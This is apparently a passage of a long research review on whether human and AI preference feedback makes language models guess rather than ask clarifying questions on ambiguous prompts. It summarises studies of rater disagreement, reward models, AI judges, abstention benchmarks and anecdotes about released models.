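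If the samples are representative, underspecified prompts contributed to disagreement in about 8% of all MultiPref pairs and 5% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. These estimates are rough because the samples were small. The researchers developed their categories on 100 disagreements from each dataset and checked them on another 50. With a sample of 50, an observed 20% is compatible with a true share from about 11% to 33%. The estimates also exclude unclear prompts that all the raters read the same way.

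Another of their examples contains deliberate misspellings: "!! Three x 9 minus s3v3n EQ-uals ??" Most people could work out that this means 3 × 9 − 7, which is 20. One reply said it wasn't possible to evaluate the expression, while the other offered "one possible interpretation". Raters disagreed about which was better.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues classed this as a disagreement about whether a model should refuse a task it may be unable to do. They counted such disagreements, which made up 4% of each sample, separately from those about underspecified prompts. The distinction is reasonable because the prompt is oddly spelled but has one likely meaning, as does "Who was US president in 1693?" The example shows that raters don't all prefer an attempt that flags its own guess to a refusal. But one example can't show how often they prefer such an attempt, and a rater might have rejected this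 one because it got the sum wrong.

The 20% and 22% figures have a similar limit. For underspecified prompts, the two answers typically follow different readings, so raters are often choosing between two guesses. Their choices show which reading they had in mind, but not whether they would prefer a clarifying question or a stated assumption to either guess.

An experiment by Hosking and colleagues suggests that raters may see more factual errors in an answer when it addresses a different reading of the question from their own. The experiment included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, although the prompt doesn't affect whether a statement is true. Similarly, a rater who is thinking of cricket might mark "Spain won" as false even if it is true of another sport.

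The same researchers found that when raters first checked for a list of specific errors, their overall scores depended more on those errors. Adding "assumes one reading without saying so" to the list might therefore make raters prefer such answers less often, though the experiment didn't include that item.

### One score for a divided vote

If raters are evenly divided between two answers, a reward model should give both about the same score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained several reward models and found that they often didn't. One learned to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, which run from 1 to 5. When raters agreed on the better answer, this model scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average. When some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, the gap was still 1.34 points. Even when most raters called the pair a tie, the gap was 0.86.

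Majority voting hides disagreement, but even reward models that the researchers trained on every individual label couldn't distinguish a divided vote from a unanimous one. These models predicted less extreme preferences for divided and unanimous votes alike. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49 at making this distinction.

To predict that raters will disagree about an answer, a reward model has to detect what in the prompt divides them. For example, if it doesn't detect that "World Cup" can refer to tournaments in different sports, it has no basis for predicting that cricket fans will reject the answer "Spain won".

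There is also information that a single score can't hold. If two answers have nearly equal scores, raters may think them equally good, or half may love the answer that the other half hates. To separate these cases, Zhang, Wang and colleagues had a reward model predict two numbers for each answer: a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which shows how much raters' opinions vary. The difference between two answers then has the mean μA − μB and the standard deviation

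√(σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB)

where ρ allows for raters judging similar answers alike. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, and anything beyond that counts as a preference.

Suppose "Spain won" scores 0.3 higher than "Which sport do you mean?" on average. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that about 60% of raters will call it a tie, 34% will prefer the guess and 5% the question. If the standard deviation is 2, only about 19% will call it a tie, while 46% will prefer the guess and 34% the question. The average difference is the same in both cases, but the wider spread in the second may mean that the prompt has several readings, which a developer would want to know.

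The new models recognised disagreement better, but still not very well. The best scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2. The version with means and standard deviations also predicted individual raters' choices as accurately as the ordinary models did.

### Ratings that change when repeated

Raters may disagree because they want different things, or because some of them have no settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people often give a rating because a task requires one, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever they notice. To test this, they looked for cases where the same person had rated nearly the same thing twice.

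When the same person rated an identical exchange twice in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 240 of 673 pairs of repeat ratings differed by that much. One PRISM rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions to the same exchange, in which the user wrote "Hello" and the model offered to help.

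The researchers examined 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had rated an identical exchange inconsistently. They classed 25 of them (57%) as ratings with no real preference behind them and another 14 as opinions formed on the spot, such as scores of 87 and 54 for the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. These figures cover only ratings already found to be inconsistent, and the researchers had to judge the reason for each one.

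None of this research concerned hedges or ambiguous questions, but people seem especially likely to form opinions on the spot when a prompt has several readings. A rater who has just watched cricket might take "the World Cup" to mean the cricket tournament, then a month later take it to mean the football one. She would look inconsistent even though she had judged each answer sensibly for the reading she had in mind.

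Purely random ratings wouldn't create a preference for guessing, but they would make an existing preference look weaker. If 70% of considered judgements favour "Spain won" over "Which sport do you mean?" and a fifth of all labels are coin flips, the guess wins 66% of comparisons instead of 70%. The gap in reward between the two responses falls from 0.85 to 0.66.

Inconsistency may be partly systematic, though. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test whether inconsistent raters also prefer plain or confident answers. If they do, part of the apparent dislike of hedges could come from people who weren't thinking hard about the answers.

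### How AI judges score clarification

Language models that judge answers also choose winners when people disagree about which answer is better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave a judge pairs of answers from both datasets, using the prompt from the popular Arena-Hard benchmark, and counted how often it chose a winner instead of declaring a tie.

| Human raters | Judge names a winner, MultiPref | Judge names a winner, HelpSteer2 |
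|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the better answer | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Disagreed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Disagreed, with strong preferences both ways | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge was at least as likely to pick a winner when people had strong and opposite preferences as when they agreed. A judge that treats one reading as obvious will therefore hide a disagreement that human raters could have revealed.

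The researchers also tested how a judge scores different ways of handling an unclear prompt. They took underspecified prompts from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out, and had the judge score answers from three models. On average, the judge gave 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several possibilities and 6.94 to clarifying questions.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues regard this as a bias because both approaches are legitimate, but it could also be a reasonable preference. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a conditional answer was worth more to the asker than a clarifying question at both levels of confidence. The two groups of answers may also have come from different prompts. Models probably ask for clarification more often when a prompt is hard to answer any other way, and a judge might score any reply to such a prompt lower.

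The researchers compared models' replies to the same prompts on WildBench, the benchmark whose judge grades answers from 1 to 10. They used one of their reward models to find the 50 prompts most likely to divide raters, and judged eight of these to be underspecified. For six of the eight, at least one model asked for clarification instead of answering directly, and the clarifying reply lost in five of those six cases. This suggests a preference for direct answers, but if each result were a coin flip, at least five losses in six would still happen about 11% of the time.

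In one of these cases, a user asked for three natural Spanish translations of an obscure and sexually suggestive English phrase. Google's Gemini 1.5 warned that a translation might be offensive and asked what the phrase meant. The judge gave it 2 points. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo said the phrase was somewhat ambiguous, then gave three translations for different contexts, and got 8. Both replies flagged the ambiguity, so that alone doesn't explain the difference in scores. The judge may have penalised Gemini for not answering, for the warning, or for both.

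A clarifying question can also score badly with human raters if they treat it as a refusal. When Hosking and colleagues compared ten types of error, refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's overall score more than any other, and far more than a factual error. A clarifying question treated this way could score lower than a confident answer that misinterprets the question.

### Clarifying questions in a whole conversation

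Few experiments seem to have had people directly rate clarifying questions, conditional answers or flagged typos, even in 2025 and 2026. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes close. In that study, 180 people used an assistant for six everyday decisions, and the researchers compared conversations in which the assistant asked clarifying questions with ones in which it didn't.

Clarifying questions made participants more satisfied and more likely to feel that the assistant had understood them, which suggests that people don't simply dislike such questions. But these participants had answered the questions and received a recommendation, whereas a rater making a single-turn judgement sees only the question. The result fits the idea that clarifying questions lose in preference data because raters judge them too early, but doesn't prove it, because the experiment had no group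 that rated the questions on their own.

Helping with these decisions also differed from answering a question like "Who won the World Cup in 2023?" because the assistant asked about people's preferences to tailor its advice. Someone choosing between several good options may welcome questions more than someone who wants a single fact and thinks the meaning of their question is obvious.

People often guess what ambiguous wording means instead of asking. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined conversations between people working together on a building task and found that the builders rarely asked for clarification when the wording was ambiguous. One builder, told to do "the same thing", went ahead and then discovered that much of the work had to be mirrored. Given the same conversation, a language model asked which way to mirror the blocks before starting. The builders'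 behaviour doesn't show how they would have rated the model's question, but raters who often guess in their own conversations may see nothing wrong with a model that does the same.

Satisfaction can also be a misleading guide to whether clarifying questions help. Zheng and colleagues deliberately included recommendations that broke a requirement the user had stated. After clarifying questions, people spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were especially likely to accept a fault in something the assistant had asked about. Someone who had been asked about their budget, for example, might assume that the recommendation was within it. Ratings collected at the end of such conversations would favour clarifying questions, even though some of the satisfied users would have accepted a recommendation that broke their requirements.

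## How feedback training changes a model's behaviour

If raters dislike clarifying questions, this affects users only when training makes the model ask fewer of them. Researchers can check this by giving the same prompts to a model before and after a stage of training. Zhou and colleagues made such comparisons for statements of fact and found that models with RLHF used more emphatic phrases than hedges. The most detailed comparison for clarifying questions measures models against conversations between people.

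### Clarification before and after preference training

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, took 100 conversations from each of three collections: online emotional support, English lessons in a chatroom, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave a model the conversation up to that point and had it write the next message, so that they could compare what the person and the model did at the same point in the conversation.

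They counted three kinds of message that help people establish what they both understand, known as grounding acts:

| Act | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Checks what the other person meant | A student says being class leader is like being a president or mayor, and the teacher asks if that means a head girl |
| Follow-up | Asks for more about something already clear | Someone's friends are upset that she is changing jobs, and the supporter asks if she is happy about the new one |
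| Acknowledgement | Only signals understanding | "I see" |

GPT-4 sorted the messages into these groups. It did fairly well on messages the researchers had labelled by hand, but only 32 of those were clarifications.

The researchers measured how often each act occurred and whether the model used it in the same places as the person. For the second measure they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

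κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person and a model each clarify in 30 of 1,000 messages, but only five of those messages are the same. They agree on 95% of messages, mostly because neither clarifies. Chance alone would produce 94.18% agreement, so κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about 0.14. Shaikh and colleagues multiply κ by 100, so they would report this as 14.

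GPT-3.5 asked for clarification in none of its support messages and 0.57% of its teaching messages, compared with 3.05% for human supporters and 3.77% for human teachers. Its messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain any of the three acts. An OpenAI model trained by an older method asked follow-up questions about as often as human supporters did, but the two models may differ in many ways that OpenAI hasn't published.

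The researchers therefore trained an open model, Mistral 7B, themselves. They began with supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, a set of conversations, and saved ten versions along the way. They then applied DPO with preference pairs from UltraFeedback and saved ten more, testing each version on the emotional-support conversations.

Supervised fine-tuning had no detectable effect on agreement with people. Under DPO, agreement, measured by κ, fell as training went on. The correlation between the amount of training and κ was −0.78 for clarification, −0.70 for follow-ups and −0.89 for acknowledgements, where −1 would be a perfectly straight decline.

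A correlation describes how steady a decline is, not how large. For clarifications, agreement with people (κ) was 12.4 in the version with supervised fine-tuning and 9.8 in the version with DPO, and the margins of error were larger than either number. The share of messages that clarified rose from 0.47% to 0.93%. The published percentages fit about 850 messages per model, so the rise would be from about four clarifications to eight.

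There are two other reasons for caution. The ten versions came from a single training run, and a second run might have gone differently. The researchers also started DPO from the version that had scored highest for agreement. When scores are noisy, the highest is usually partly due to luck, so that version would probably have scored lower on the next measurement even without DPO.

Shaikh and colleagues also tested versions of Llama 7B that other researchers had trained on human preferences. Some were trained with DPO and others with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for training a model to get higher scores from a reward model.

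| Version of Llama 7B | Messages that clarify | κ for clarification | Messages that follow up | κ for follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 3.01% | 14.5 | 15.6% | 18.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.24% | 14.4 | 15.2% | 19.1 |
| Then DPO | 2.11% | 5.2 | 11.2% | 12.1 |
| Then PPO | 2.58% | 6.5 | 12.1% | 13.2 |

After PPO, κ was 39% lower on average across the three acts, and for clarification it fell by more than half. The rate of grounding acts fell by an average of 7%, but the clarification rate again rose, from 2.24% to 2.58%. So the claim that preference training makes models ask less holds for follow-up questions in all three comparisons, but for clarification in only one, where the drop was very small.

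The fall in κ also depends on only a few messages. In the example with 1,000 messages, κ drops from 14 to 7 if the model and the person clarify in the same place three times instead of five. Still, agreement fell in every comparison, across two models, two algorithms and two sources of preferences, which would be surprising if preference training had no effect.

Matching human supporters is a demanding standard, because two good supporters might clarify at different moments. When pairs of people with counselling jobs wrote the next message for the same 50 conversations, their agreement on when to clarify (κ) was 48, far above any model's, but that figure is based on only four clarifications.

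Telling a model to clarify didn't fix the problem. When the researchers added this instruction to GPT-3.5's prompt, clarifications rose from none to 1.16% of messages, but agreement with people fell slightly below chance. Follow-up questions rose from 11% to 42%, above the human rate of 28%. Moon's prompts similarly made models abstain much more often without making them better at choosing when to abstain.

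### Questions in the preference data

To look for a cause in the training data, Shaikh and colleagues searched UltraFeedback for answers containing any question. They found one in 13.77% of preferred answers and 18.35% of dispreferred ones. If the two groups are the same size, about 43% of the answers containing a question were preferred.

These preferences came from a language model, so they aren't evidence about human raters. GPT-4 scored the answers, according to *UltraFeedback* (2023), the paper that introduced the dataset. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) explains how these scores became pairs. Each prompt had four answers, drawn from several models, and GPT-4 rated them for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The answer with the highest overall score became the preferred one, and one of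 the other three, chosen at random, became the dispreferred one.

GPT-4 may not have marked answers down for asking questions. Weaker models probably wrote more of the losing answers, so anything weaker models do often would be more common in those answers. The count also includes questions that don't ask for clarification, such as "Would you like another example?" at the end of a complete answer. A better test would use human labels to compare clarifying questions with direct answers of similar quality.

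The Llama 7B results are more relevant to the effect of human judgements, because those models learned from human preferences. But Shaikh and colleagues didn't report how many questions that preference data contained, so it isn't clear whether its raters preferred answers without questions.

### Clarification in real chats

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied logs of people's own conversations with chatbots. The models clarified in about 2% of their turns, and users in 6% of theirs.

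But that compares assistants with users, who have different jobs in a conversation. In a third collection, a person played the assistant and also clarified in only about 2% of turns, so a low rate doesn't by itself mean that a model clarifies too little.

Users' replies are better evidence of a problem. Users corrected the assistant or reworded their request in about 23% of their turns with a model, compared with 7% when a person played the assistant. Early problems also tended to continue. In one set of logs, the chance that a user's message was a correction or rewording was 12% at the start and 30% after another correction or rewording.

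The researchers turned these logs into a test called RIFTS, with 1,740 opening messages, some of which need a clarifying or follow-up question. The tested models behaved correctly on 96% of the messages that didn't need a question, but on only 2% of those that did. Some of the labels are debatable because they depend on a prediction of what the user would do next. For example, "What causes tailbone pain?" is labelled as needing clarification, although a list of common causes would be a reasonable reply.

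Neither the logs nor the test compares a model before and after training, so they can't establish that feedback caused the behaviour. They do suggest that the problem extends beyond emotional support.

### Preference training in AbstentionBench

Preference training made models more cautious in another set of comparisons, from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark combines 20 datasets containing over 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. For example, a model is asked how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but isn't told the dog's weight.

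Two of the benchmark's six categories are closely related to ambiguity. "Underspecified intent" covers questions that leave out something about what the user wants, such as which country they mean. "Underspecified context" covers problems that leave out information needed to answer them. The researchers made some of these by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics problems. The other categories include false premises and questions with no known answer.

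Abstention here includes replies that say "I don't know", ask a clarifying question, or point out an ambiguity and answer each reading. A language model classified each reply as abstention or not, and matched the researchers' own labels 88% of the time. The main score is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the tested model abstained.

The researchers tested the Tülu 3 models, whose developers released a version after each stage of training. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which used automatically checked mathematics problems and instructions.

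| Stage | Recall, 8 billion parameters | Recall, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Llama 3.1 | 44% | 49% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 57% |
| Then DPO | 53% | 67% |
| Then RLVR | 51% | 66% |

Preference training with DPO raised recall by 10 percentage points at both model sizes, while RLVR, which trains on automatically checked answers, lowered it by one or two. This is the closest available comparison of the two approaches, but it doesn't isolate the effect of human ratings, because an AI judge can also label preference pairs.

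The increase under DPO is compatible with the Mistral result because the two studies measured different things. A model can become better at rejecting false premises while its clarifying questions become less like people's. Kirichenko and colleagues also warn that Tülu's training data included examples from CoCoNot, one of the benchmark's sources, so the model had already been trained on similar questions.

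Unlike the average, recall for underspecified context got worse with Tülu's training, dropping sharply during supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suggest this happened because the training data contained too few problems with missing information. OpenAI's researchers gave a similar explanation for why InstructGPT accepted false premises.

### Training for reasoning and checked answers

Training models to reason at length had a much larger effect. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models their developers had started from. Recall fell from 66% for Llama 3.3 70B to 46% for DeepSeek R1 Distill, and from 71% for Qwen2.5 32B to 43% for s1.1. The paper's headline figure of 24% appears to be the average of these two falls in percentage points. Relative to the original models' recall, the falls were 30% and 39%.

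The reasoning models often expressed doubt while reasoning, then gave a definite answer. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, it answered ordinary questions correctly more often. However, it did not abstain more often on one set of incomplete mathematics problems, and it abstained less often on another.

The test itself may have caused part of the drop for s1.1, because the researchers inserted the words "Final Answer:" after the model's reasoning, which encourages an answer more than a clarifying question. Not every reasoning model did badly. OpenAI's o1 had a recall of 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%.

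The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding correct answers, because DeepSeek R1 Distill learned from the outputs of a larger reasoning model. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) comes closer by testing models before and after reinforcement learning. On mathematics problems with no answer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of the time before this training and 8% afterwards. Refusals fell for all four models on all three benchmarks.

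When scoring compares replies with stored answers, a reply that a number is missing never matches, so a model can learn to supply a number even on problems where doing so makes no sense.

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found the same pattern in newer models, including versions of Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. They used 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from QuestBench, which includes school mathematics problems with one number removed. Every reasoning model did worse on questions that called for abstention than on ordinary ones. The non-reasoning versions, taken together, did better on the questions that called for abstention, mainly because of four of the six model pairs.

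The result is striking because the prompt had warned the reasoning models that information might be missing. They often identified what was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning, then carried on. People tested on a small selection of the questions recognised most of those that couldn't be answered, and spent about as long on them as on ordinary questions. However, they had seen examples of both kinds, and for each question they first chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", then typed an answer or explained what was missing. That choice makes it easier to object to a question than in a normal conversation.

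Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the difference between versions to training for reasoning. This is plausible, but both versions in a pair can be trained separately from the same base model, so they may differ in other ways. The difference is consistent across model families, which makes a coincidence less likely.

Other work suggests that models can detect a defect in a question without mentioning it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to say when a problem is unsolvable. Su and Cardie similarly found that models could often identify ambiguous questions when asked to, but when the models answered such questions, the highest clarification rate was about 5%, and it fell further when the researchers supplied relevant passages. For questions like these, feedback might only need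 to change what a model writes, because the model can already recognise the problem.

Most of the evidence on checked answers comes from mathematics, where a problem with a missing number may have infinitely many answers. "Who won the World Cup in 2023?" doesn't name the sport, but it has four answers that a model can list. A model that answers "Spain won" has chosen a real reading of the question, while a model that invents a missing number has made up part of the problem. Training could affect these two habits differently.

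### Confidence about facts

An early and often cited sign that training can harm how a model handles uncertainty came from factual questions. If a model is calibrated, about 70% of the answers it considers 70% likely are correct. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions after pretraining but less so after the later stages of training.

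*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracked similar changes across the training stages of open models. One was a Mistral 7B model trained on UltraChat and then UltraFeedback, almost the same recipe that Shaikh and colleagues used. The models' probabilities became more concentrated at every stage, including RLVR, and the paper links this to more confident errors.

Later stages don't always make a model less careful about facts. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) tested OLMo 3 Instruct, another open model with 7 billion parameters. The DPO version made more claims that the evidence supported, and refused more often, than the version that had only supervised fine-tuning. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), some of OLMo 3's preference labels came from GPT models, so this is again weak evidence about human raters.

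A model's calibration doesn't determine how it responds to ambiguous questions. Suppose a test contains 100 ambiguous questions, and the stored answer matches the most likely reading in 70 of them. A model that always answers according to the most likely reading, and gives each answer a 70% probability, is perfectly calibrated on this test even if it never mentions the ambiguity. The asker usually sees only the reply, not the probability. A badly calibrated model could still ask "Which sport do you mean?" whenever a question needed clarifying.

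Multiple-choice tests can also remove the ambiguity. If the options for the World Cup question are Spain, England, Sweden and Australia, which were the semi-finalists in women's football, the model can infer the sport from them.

### Separating one stage from another

Developers usually run training stages in a fixed order. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) points out that a single sequence can't separate a stage's own effect from the effects of earlier stages. For instance, the fall in abstention after RLVR in Tülu 3 might have been larger or smaller if the model hadn't gone through DPO first.

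That study, which is about values, trained copies of each model along five paths. All began with supervised fine-tuning. Some copies stopped there, some then received either DPO or a form of reinforcement learning, and others received both, in either order. The same design would work for ambiguous questions. If reinforcement learning reduced clarifying questions whether it came before or after DPO, researchers could rule out the order of training as the explanation.

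Comparisons of released models are weaker evidence because a new training stage usually brings new data as well as a new method. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) calls its own comparisons observational for this reason. The stages can also overlap. In OLMo 3 Instruct, the first stage in the published sequence is supervised fine-tuning, but it starts from a model that has already had supervised training to reason. The OLMo 3 family also includes models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which could help researchers study the effect of training on checked answers without the influence of stages in between.

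The Mistral experiment avoids some of these problems because Shaikh and colleagues controlled the training and measured it as it progressed. It is reasonable evidence that DPO on UltraFeedback reduced agreement with people in one small model, but it can't show which feature of the preferred answers was responsible. They contained fewer questions, but they may also have been longer, more confident or more complete, and any of these could have taught the model to presume it had understood. To find out, researchers would have to retrain the model after changing only one feature of the feedback.

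## How released models have answered ambiguous and mistyped questions

Much of the argument about whether feedback makes answers vague or overconfident is based on odd questions people have typed into released models. The examples include both kinds of answer. In 2022 an OpenAI model often answered "Are bugs real?" by saying there was no simple answer, and in 2025 another answered "Yes" to "Were any mammoths still alive in December?"

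### "Are bugs real?"

In 2022 a writer using the name janus reported in *Mysteries of mode collapse* that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave very similar replies each time it was asked the same question, saying that there is no one answer. Janus called this mode collapse, meaning that a model strongly favours a few of the many sensible replies. The pretrained model davinci gave much more varied text.

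The reply was also hard to change. Janus edited it partway through to say that some people believe in bugs because they naively mistake shadows for substance, then let the model continue. The text still ended with the same sentence as before, that it is up to the individual to decide whether bugs are real. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, changed little until the output turned into nonsense.

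A commenter then measured how likely the model was to begin its reply in each way:

| First word or letter | Probability | Usual reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 38% | "Yes, bugs are real" |
| "There" | 36% | "There is no simple answer", then a yes for each meaning |
| "B" | 12% | "Bugs are real" |

The model gave a plain yes about half the time. At temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely next token, it gave a plain yes every time. Another reader got the same result and said the original post had led them to expect about 90% for the vague reply, not 36%.

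The two accounts are more consistent than they seem. The model gave similar probabilities to starting its reply with "Yes" and with "There". Once it had started with "There", it was often more than 99% sure of each following word, so the vague replies were nearly identical. Displaying one vague reply with its word-by-word probabilities makes the whole reply look inevitable, although the model could easily have started with "Yes".

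The share of straightforward replies also depended on the wording of the request. It rose above 95% when the commenter asked the model to answer "clearly and concisely", but only from 50% to 55% when the commenter asked it to answer "frankly".

The vague reply was typically that the answer is yes if you mean one thing by "bugs" and also yes if you mean another. The conditions were unnecessary because both readings have the same answer. Another reader suggested that the model had learned a stock reply for questions like "Are ghosts real?" and was using it too widely. The model readily confirmed that bananas and cows are real, but it added many qualifications about people.

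### How OpenAI trained text-davinci-002

Janus originally blamed RLHF in the post's title, but corrected it after several sources said that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF to train text-davinci-002. OpenAI then published that it had used supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model answers that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* gives the same account and adds that OpenAI did use RLHF for the next model, text-davinci-003.

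Human raters therefore still shaped the model by selecting its training examples. The model was trained to copy answers with a perfect score, and the training didn't directly penalise the others. If raters gave perfect scores to even-handed answers about controversial subjects, fine-tuning could have taught the model that style, and the model could then have used it in answers about insects.

RLHF may also have affected text-davinci-002 indirectly. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said the highly rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models. If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up their tendencies by imitating their answers. OpenAI didn't say how it had trained the earlier models.

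*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* tried to reproduce janus's results on text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. When janus asked text-davinci-002 for a random whole number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97. Text-davinci-003 didn't, and across several such prompts neither RLHF nor text-davinci-002's training consistently narrowed the range of answers. A story prompt that had seemed to reveal a quirk of text-davinci-002 produced the same quirk in davinci. The post reports no result for the bug question, so it doesn't show whether RLHF would make that reply more or less common.

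Commenters also objected to the measure, how evenly a model spreads its probability over the next token. A model could phrase "it depends" in many ways and score as varied. One commenter had found that when writing poetry, text-davinci-003 returned to the same cheerful tone in different words much more persistently than text-davinci-002 did.

### Months without a year

*Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?* describes models that guess when people would expect a different answer or a clarifying question. When asked for a single word, the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 answered "Yes" to the question about Obama and to one about mammoths, usually with a probability close to 100%. When asked about the social status of Black people in Alabama in June, it answered "Enslaved". Changing the month made no difference, nor did replacing Obama with George Washington.

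The post compares several models, though not systematically. GPT-4o gave the answer a person would expect more often than GPT-4.1 did. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning gave it even less often than GPT-4.1, but was much more likely to reply "Unclear" or "Year?" The reply "Year?" shows that a model can still ask a clarifying question when limited to one word, though the limit makes asking awkward.

When it could answer in a full sentence, GPT-4.1 wrote that in June, during the era of segregation, Black people in Alabama faced discrimination. The answer includes the period the model had assumed but not the fact that the question lacked a year, and it makes June sound special. A reader could easily miss that the model had made an assumption.

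When asked about mammoths, Gemini 2.5 Pro noted in its reasoning that the question was ambiguous. It then took the question to be whether the species had ever lived through a December, and answered "Yes". When the user challenged this, it suggested that the question might be about the final December before mammoths died out. It didn't mention the most recent December in either reply. Asking for clarification won't help much if the model offers the wrong readings.

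Some readers couldn't reproduce the answers. One tried Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's website and got none of them. Another asked it about Alabama in June, and the model interpreted the question as a person would, replying that it had no information about June 2025, which was after its training data ended. The post's author pointed out that the website starts each conversation with a long system prompt (instructions from the developer) that includes the date. The author had used the models without a system prompt and got the odd answers from Claude models too, though only for some of the questions.

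The date is a likely reason for the difference, but the system prompt contains many other instructions. A system prompt containing only the date would be a better test.

Another writer experimented with ChatGPT, mostly using GPT-4, and found that it answered differently about mammoths than about other extinct animals. It answered "No" about Steller's sea cows, Neanderthals, brachiosaurs and several others, whether asked about December or March. It answered "Yes" about mammoths, even without a one-word limit, and explained that they lived in regions where December was "part of their natural environment". It answered "No" when the writer asked about "mainland mammoths".

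The writer explained that a small group of mammoths survived on Wrangel Island, north of Siberia, until about 4,000 years ago. Many news articles said that mammoths were still alive when the Egyptians built the pyramids. The phrase "still alive" would then appear with "mammoths" in the training data far more often than with the names of most other extinct animals.

### Competing explanations for the December answers

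People have proposed at least five explanations for these answers:

| Explanation | What it fits | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards guesses | Models answer without objecting | Why they guess a different year from people |
| The prompt resembles an exam question | Answers about well-known historical periods | "Yes" about mammoths without the one-word limit |
| Training text often has no date | Models can't tell which June a writer meant | Why GPT-4o did better than GPT-4.1 |
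| Familiar associations | Different answers for mainland mammoths | Why GPT-5 more often replied "Year?" |
| The one-word limit | Little room to ask or explain | Why models chose "Yes" when "No" is as short |

Association is the best-supported explanation for these answers, because small changes to a question changed the answer. When asked whether the people ruling Germany on 7 December were Nazis, GPT-4.1 gave "yes" a probability of 100%, but only 20% for 12 December, probably because 7 December is associated with Pearl Harbor. GPT-5 was less sensitive to this association. It said "yes" about 50% of the time for both dates, although much less often for 4 December.

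The explanations can also work together. When a question gives no date, familiar associations could determine which year a model chooses, and the rewards for guessing that Kalai and colleagues describe could explain why it chooses one at all. One commenter combined these ideas with the exam explanation. A demand for a single word may suggest an automatic grader, so the best guess is whatever a history test would accept. The commenter quoted reasoning from GPT-5 that seemed to treat the question as part of a test with some context missing.

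A more speculative idea in the post is that training on mathematics and programming leads models to read "in December" as "in at least one December". Gemini's reasoning fits this idea, but nobody in the discussion tested it.

Human raters aren't essential to any of these explanations, since associations come mostly from pretraining and automatic tests can also reward guessing.

### What a few prompts can show about causes

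A single example proves that a model can give a certain reply, but it is weak evidence of how often the model does so, especially if someone tried many prompts and posted the strangest results. A few attempts can mislead even when the prompt is fixed. If text-davinci-002 gave the vague reply about bugs 36% of the time, someone who asked three times would have about a one in four chance of never seeing it and about a 5% chance of seeing it every time.

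The commenter avoided this problem by reading the probabilities directly, which don't depend on which replies happen to come up. The result still applies to only one wording, and the phrase "clearly and concisely" alone changed it completely.

Pairs of prompts that differ in one detail are more informative. The change from "mammoths" to "mainland mammoths" is good evidence that something about the word "mammoths" matters, beyond the missing year. It doesn't prove that news coverage is responsible, since "mainland" also suggests that the asker may already know about the island.

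Comparisons between released models, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, can't isolate the effect of human feedback. People can easily blame the wrong kind of training. In the argument over janus's post, for example, many people accepted that RLHF had caused the behaviour of a model that hadn't been through it.

### How often released models ask for clarification

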